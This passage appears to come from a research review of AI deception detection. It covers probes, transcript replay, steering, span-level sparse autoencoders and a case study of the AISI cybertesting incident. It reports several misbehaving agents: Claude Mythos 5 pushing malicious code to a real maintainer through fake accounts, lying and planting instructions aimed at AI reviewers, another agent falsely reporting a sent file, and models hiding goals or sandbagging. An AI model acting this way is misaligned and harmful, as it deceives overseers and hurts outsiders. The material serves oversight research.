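The probes should help most with introspective falsehoods, because the text alone may contain no evidence of them. In the first test, models answered a multiple-choice question the same way all ten times, then received a hint that pointed to another answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept cases in which the visible answer didn't mention the hint, removed the reasoning, and asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. The axial and EFC probes did consistently better than the two single-token probes. With thresholds set on FIBS, the axial probe caught 53–97% of the false answers from most models at a false-alarm rate of 0–7%. The single-token probes caught at most 42%.

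A second test used false answers from Chinese models about politically sensitive topics. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, but the thresholds carried over less well. On Kimi K3, the axial and EFC probes flagged every deceptive answer, while the single-token probes, MLPEnsemble and LinearEnsemble, flagged 43% and 17%. None of the four flagged an honest answer. The single-token probes ranked the answers almost perfectly, but their scores had shifted from those on the training data, so an auditor using them without labelled examples from the new setting would have missed most of the lies.

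The third test used eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. All four probes did about equally well, with median AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.91. The model's relative preference for "Yes" or "No" scored 0.91, and an activation oracle scored 0.94. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies, ranging from 5% to 94% across models.

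One of these models steers users towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. For free users, it behaves like the original model. The comparison is especially clean because the model denies having this goal in both cases and the two prompts differ by only one line. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, the axial probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and only 2% of those to free users, so it isn't just responding to the form of a denial. It did rank the denials to free users somewhat above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75.

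The AUROC was lowest, at 0.63, for a model trained to do badly on maths questions in English. It rose to 0.93 when the previous turn contained an example of the model doing so. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model didn't really believe it had the goal until it saw the example. But the example also puts evidence of the behaviour into the transcript, which makes the lie more like the contextual ones in the training data.

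### A wider view or a more flexible classifier?

The axial probe covers more tokens than a linear probe and can learn more complicated patterns. The table helps separate the effects of these two differences. The parameter counts and validation results are for Qwen3.5-397B, and the validation AUROCs of the two ensembles are averages over their single-layer probes. The next two columns give the share of positive SHADE-Arena steps caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

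| Probe | Tokens used | Parameters | AUROC on held-out FIBS data | Caught, Kimi K3 | Caught, Nemotron-3 Ultra | Median AUROC, hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | Last one | 25 thousand | 0.925 | 16% | 46% | 0.90 |
| MLPEnsemble | Last one | 6.3 million | 0.956 | 31% | 39% | 0.89 |
| EFC | Last exchange | 3.2 million | 0.997 | 65% | 29% | 0.90 |
| Axial | Last exchange | 7.3 million | 0.998 | 61% | 30% | 0.91 |

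On data like the training set, a wider view of the tokens and layers seems to matter more than the number of parameters. EFC has half as many parameters as MLPEnsemble but does much better. It also does almost as well as the axial probe, so attention over the grid adds little to simpler statistics about the same tokens. The results for Kimi K3 suggest the same.

The order reverses on Nemotron-3 Ultra, where the simplest probe caught the most. But the wider probes did best on held-out FIBS data from this model, so they may have learned patterns that don't carry over to agents. The differences on Kimi K3 may also be exaggerated. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings on Qwen3.5-397B, and those settings worked poorly for MLPEnsemble on Kimi K3. The single-token probes were still improving at the highest learning rate the researchers tried.

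The hidden-goal results may be so close because the follow-up question makes the model gather the relevant information at its answer, in which case probing one token could be enough. In a separate comparison without a follow-up question, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 on seven of the models, while single-layer linear probes on the last token ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 depending on the layer. That comparison also included the model's reasoning, so the two setups differ in more than the follow-up question.

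Researchers could settle the question by training the axial probe on only the last token, and a linear probe on the average over the whole exchange. Hollinsworth and colleagues report neither experiment. Their results support using more tokens and layers in some settings, but don't show that deception is generally a pattern across the grid that no single activation contains.

### Replaying another model's transcript

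Probes need activations, which outsiders can't get from closed models. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) replayed transcripts from closed models through an open model and probed the open model's activations. Their benchmark has 477 variants of everyday tasks with email, shopping and other simulated apps. Each variant adds some pressure, such as a notice from an authority or a broken file. In one task, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the same filename, sent it, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

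Gemini 3.8 Flash compared each report with what the agent had observed and done. It classified deception as falsification, concealment (leaving out a known problem) or equivocation (describing a known problem evasively). Among the runs it could judge, the share it found deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 (472 runs) to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the deceptive reports were falsifications.

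Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe for each kind of deception on one layer of GLM-4.7-Flash, partly on synthetic dialogues. They scored each run by its highest token score. On Gemini runs, only 37 of which were deceptive, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. However, with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 21 of the deceptive runs (56.8%). It caught 7 (18.9%) when the threshold flagged 1% of neutral turns, and all 37 when it flagged 5%.

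An AUROC measures how well a detector ranks runs, but a deployed monitor has to use a threshold. The AUROC here also compares whole runs, while the false-alarm rate counts turns. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so independent false alarms on 1% of turns would affect about 15% of honest runs. An AUROC of 0.979 rules that out if both figures use the same run scores, because with only 18.9% of deceptive runs above the threshold, at most about 2.6% of honest runs could be above it too. Either the false alarms are concentrated in a few runs, or the neutral turns come from somewhere else. The probe may therefore be more useful than the catch rates suggest, if an auditor can set the threshold on whole runs.

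Combining the three probes made detection worse. At the 2% threshold, the combined detector caught only 14 of 39 deceptive runs. Presumably 37 of those 39 were the falsifications, and the first probe alone had caught 21 of them. Each extra probe adds its own false alarms, so the thresholds have to be stricter. This is a drawback of using a separate detector for each kind of deception, an approach that Natarajan and colleagues suggest may be worthwhile.

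Replaying a transcript also changes what the probe measures. GLM-4.7-Flash processes the tool error and the false report, and its activations may represent the contradiction between them. They can't contain information about the original agent's belief or intention unless the text reveals it. The probe is in effect a text monitor that takes little compute, so it couldn't distinguish two models that wrote the same denial when only one of them was lying.

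### From a score to an explanation

A probe score doesn't show what the lie is about, which earlier information it contradicts, or why the model told it. An attention probe's weights show which tokens contributed most to the score, but those tokens may not have contributed to the lie.

Researchers can test whether a probe's direction affects the model by adding it to the activations. Bajwa and Poesio did this with two kinds of direction, one from logistic regression, which finds the best boundary between deceptive and honest examples, and one that was the difference between the two groups' average activations. They calibrated both so that a strength of 1 moved the average honest activation to the deceptive average, and measured how much adding each one changed the model's judgement of whether a transcript was deceptive.

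Logistic regression detected deception better on new data, but the difference in averages was better for steering. At a strength of 2 on familiar data, the difference in averages moved the model's judgement by 1.53 times the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts, compared with 0.13 times for logistic regression. On one of the new test sets, the logistic regression direction moved the judgement slightly the wrong way. A classifier can do well by using features that accompany deception but don't affect what the model does.

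Steering with either direction had little effect on the model's own answers on new data. A language model rated how deceptive the answers were on a ten-point scale, and steering changed the average by at most 1.4 points. So even a direction that changes how the model judges deception may not be involved in producing it. Detection and steering can also work best at different layers. For sycophancy, the best layer for detection was 19 of 32, and the best layers for steering were 6 to 10.

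Hollinsworth and colleagues report no such intervention on their probes. Intervening would be harder with the axial probe, which has no single direction to add. They could still change the cells that most affect its score and see whether the agent becomes more likely to admit what it did. Without a test like this, the Bird Labs result shows that the probe responds to something closely related to having the goal, but not that this state causes the denial.

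### Features learned over spans

Features offer another way to use a larger unit. A sparse autoencoder finds them without examples labelled as deceptive, and researchers can then describe them in words. But a standard sparse autoencoder is trained on each token separately, and many of its features respond to particular words or punctuation. Three newer methods use the order of tokens, each with a different assumption about time.

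Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that meaning changes slowly along a text while grammar changes from word to word. They set aside 20% of the features for meaning, and train these to be similar at neighbouring tokens and different across unrelated texts. If $z_t^{(i)}$ holds these features at token t of text i, and s is cosine similarity, the main term of the added loss is

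$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_j \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}.$$

On exam questions, the resulting features grouped tokens by subject and by question, while a comparable standard method grouped them mainly by part of speech. Simple classifiers also predicted the subject more accurately from the resulting features, with little or no loss of accuracy on grammar. The tests used two small models, Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B.

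In *Priors in Time*, Lubana and colleagues criticize standard autoencoders for treating token positions as independent, according to Der, Kamath and Thompson's *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026). Their method splits each activation into a part predictable from the earlier context and a part that the current token adds. This could suit sudden changes better, because a brief intention that doesn't follow from the context should appear in the second part instead of being smoothed away.

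Der and colleagues use the simplest method of the three. They average the activations over a whole turn of conversation and train the autoencoder on the average:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}x_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \bar{x} - \text{dec}(\text{enc}(\bar{x}))\rVert^2.$$

T is the set of tokens in the turn, enc converts activations to features, and dec converts features back to activations. The assumption is that important properties of a turn, such as its topic or style, affect many of its tokens, while details of individual words cancel out.

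Der and colleagues tested the features by running Qwen2.5-7B on recorded conversations between people and other chatbots. In one conversation, the chatbot had wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged features included one described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The standard features covered digits and numerical reasoning, but none of the top ones had a description that mentioned an error. For a technical outline about car safety, the turn-averaged features identified the automotive topic and the regulatory content, while the standard ones mainly identified the outline format and common words.

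Der and colleagues chose these examples by hand to illustrate the contrast. The first example doesn't necessarily show that Qwen recognised the chatbot's mistake. Another model wrote the feature's description from the texts that activate it most, and the feature might instead respond to a kind of puzzle that the recorded chatbots usually got wrong. Running the same puzzle with the correct answer, 88, would help to distinguish these explanations.

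There is independent evidence that some information does persist along a text. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how similar activations are at two positions a distance τ apart:

$$c_\ell(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi^{(\ell)}_{T-\tau}\cdot\phi^{(\ell)}_{T}\big],$$

where φ is a standardised activation and T the later position. Similarity at long distances increased with depth in the models they studied, as did the length of time that features stayed active. Removing the persistent features reduced the similarity. This supports looking for slowly changing features, especially in later layers, but it doesn't show that deception is one of them.

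Averaging, like mean pooling, would hide a short lie, because a feature active on 5 of 1,000 tokens would contribute only 0.5% of its usual strength to the average. Bhalla and colleagues' loss has a similar problem, because it discourages high-level features from appearing at one token and disappearing at the next. Der and colleagues also trained a nested version, in which half of the features reconstruct the average and the full set reconstructs individual tokens. It reconstructed tokens almost as accurately as a standard autoencoder and still found the feature for incorrect answers, so a researcher may not have to choose between the two scales.

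Turn-level features also make attribution graphs much smaller. At about 128 active features per token, a ten-turn conversation of 4,000 tokens has roughly 512,000 active features at each layer, while the turn-averaged version has about 1,280. Der and colleagues built graphs from these features and checked the connections with interventions. Such a graph could show that an unexpected tool result in one turn influenced a false report in a later one. But if the lie depends on a single number, as it did when Opus 4.6 reported 491 instead of 492, the averages might be almost the same whichever number the model gave.

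## A deceptive agent run, studied by replaying it

A detector can flag a deceptive agent without showing what led the agent to behave that way. To investigate the cause, researchers can restart the run from some point with part of its history changed and count how often the agent repeats the behavior. The unit of explanation is then the whole run, including everything the agent had learned and tried before it acted.

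In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked several models to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute's testers had left internet access on and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs.

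XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. The model first tried permitted methods and failed. It then submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had no part in the exercise, and used fake accounts to press for the code's approval. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called it an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix it while trying to add the malicious code again. Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

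The transcript clearly shows that these messages were deceptive. It is less clear whom the model thought it was deceiving, because it called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, AISI was still unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action" (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation on 23 October.

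### Restarting from an edited summary

An agent on a long task eventually runs out of room for its transcript, so it writes a summary and continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue from the edited version for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access made up the results of the model's tool calls, using information from the original transcripts where it could.

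The effect of an edit is the difference between two rates:

$$\Delta = P(\text{attack} \mid \text{history with the edit}) - P(\text{attack} \mid \text{same history without it}).$$

This uses the same logic as resampling from a sentence of a maths solution, but here the edit changes the information available to the agent, and the outcome is a course of action that can take dozens of steps.

The researchers wrote 16 clarifications, including that the network was the live internet, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, that an attack would affect real people, and that it wouldn't lead to the hidden data. They ran each model 25 times with each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, for 225 runs per model. They counted a run as an attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

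With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 runs. That result is compatible with a true attack rate as low as about 86%, so the clarifications may have lowered the rate slightly, but the attacks clearly did not depend on the model lacking this information.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section that told the model not to attack the maintainer and to undo what it had already done. They find it concerning that the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, but the instruction stopped most attacks (Δ = 0.12 − 1 = −0.88). The summary already stated that the maintainer was real and out of scope, so Mythos 5 responded far more to a direct prohibition than to the facts that should have led it not to attack.

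Two features of the setup may have weakened the clarifications. The edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model received the new facts alongside a plan that didn't take them into account. The researchers also wrote the clarifications, and a model may be influenced less by their words than by its own, as in Macar and colleagues' blackmail experiments. However, the clarifications changed how Mythos 5 answered questions about the attack, so it had not simply overlooked them.

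The researchers had also removed misleading words such as "personas" from the summary in every condition. Mythos 5 attacked anyway, so those words were not necessary for it to continue.

### What the model answered when asked

The researchers sometimes asked the model about the attack instead of letting it resume the task. With about four clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task from the same kind of summary, it attacked as often as before.

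Five of the other six models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

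In many of these replays, Mythos 5 seems to have known that it was attacking a real person, by Hollinsworth and colleagues' standard of evidence for belief. But the model may have worked out the harm only when asked, as with other follow-up questions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they lack the information about its training to test this.

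The answers also changed during a run. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with the task. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this. Opus 5 assessed the tool results alone and judged that in 18 runs they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise, in 6 they were neutral, and in 1 they supported a link. An auditor who asked only at the start might have concluded that the model knew it was harming someone, while an auditor who asked only near the end might have concluded that it was mistaken.

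Mythos 5 often defended the mistaken view with poor arguments. Its most common argument was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers use such files. It also argued that a legitimate exercise would never require attacking a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This assumes that the attack was the intended solution. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found more of them in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's.

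They call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model favoured conclusions that let it continue, probably because it was trying to complete the task. The count of bad arguments is only moderate evidence for this. Every invalid argument they found supports the view that the maintainer was simulated, so a model that reaches this conclusion more often will tend to have a higher count, whatever the reason. The drift during the attack is stronger evidence, because the model became more likely to give the convenient answer while most of what it had seen supported the opposite answer.

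### Evidence from the reasoning and the activations

AISI's researchers could read the models' full chains of thought. Of the replays in which a model attacked, 11% to 57% mentioned harm to real people or systems, depending on the model. In one of these replays, Mythos 5 noticed that a real user was active in a discussion it planned to interfere with, but called the situation "presumably staged".

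Järviniemi and colleagues rely on the model's actions, its written reasoning and its answers to questions, and report no measurements of its activations. They acknowledge that the reasoning and answers are hard to verify because they come from the model under investigation.

Anthropic examined the worst run and the eight others with unsanctioned actions. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum reports that in five of the eight other runs, the model expected an AI to review its code and tried to embed instructions to influence that review. Some of the conduct therefore recurred across runs, but we can't tell from this pattern what the model believed about its targets.

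In September, Anthropic had published a study of a different incident that did include activation readings. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during an exercise in which the prompt wrongly stated that it had no internet access. In replays, clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped.

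Anthropic also showed the tool results from that run one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the run. So the model could interpret this evidence correctly, but something in the longer history made it less likely to. Someone studying each step in isolation would have missed the effect of that history.

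The activation analyses "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. A replay can't provide this kind of evidence because it compares only the model's inputs and outputs. But the evidence is weak and comes from another run, so it doesn't settle what Mythos 5 represented when it deceived the maintainer in AISI's test.

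In July, Anthropic suggested that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about belief from the model's statements alone. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read the chain of thought after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the model's text that the environment was simulated.

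### Replays that the model may recognise

To find out how widespread the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each begins with a summary of long, failed attempts by permitted means. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, the main reason given in its reasoning when it held back, and how often it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

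| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
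| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same attack rate, but GPT-5.5 might well attack if attacking were easier. The measured rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because about three-quarters of its runs reached the context limit before they were due to end.

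The starting point of a replay also matters. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 almost never tried to deliver malicious code in these exercises, but both often continued the attack when they took it over from Mythos 5's summary. The rates differ partly because the replays also counted preparation as an attack, and a model that takes over a half-finished attack may also treat it as already approved. XenoSpectrum similarly reports that recognising the harm early reduced attacks, while attacks already under way almost never stopped. Restarting the run earlier could therefore give a different attack rate.

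The model's suspicions can bias the results in either direction. It may attack more readily if it thinks the network is simulated, because nobody would get hurt, or hold back if it thinks the researchers are testing its ethics. The claim that the targets were simulated was false in the original run but is true in the replay, so a model that makes it there may simply have noticed that the targets are simulated.

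Mythos 5 seldom seems to have noticed that its tool results were simulated, and it considered the possibility in only 9% of the replays. GPT-6 Astra considered it much more often, so the researchers left that model out of their main replay results. Even within one of the 100 exercises, a model's reasoning often described the outside services as real at one point and simulated at another. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single belief that the model held throughout a run.

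It is harder to rule out that Mythos 5 suspected an ethics test. It raised this possibility in 2% of the exercises, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said a test of alignment 45% of the time. As before, the model's answers don't match its conduct, so it's unclear how much it suspected while it was acting. Newer Claude models suspected such a test more often and attacked much less. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models were being careful because they recognised the test.

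Measuring awareness from activations doesn't resolve this by itself. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's investigator, which has access to a model's internals, linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. But Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

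Combining replay with steering could help researchers measure that effect. They could restart the same run many times, with and without steering the model away from a direction associated with being tested, and compare the attack rates. If Opus 5.5 began to attack when steered, its restraint would depend at least partly on its representation of being tested. They could also strengthen a direction that represents the maintainer as a real person, and see whether this stops Mythos 5 where the written clarifications did not.
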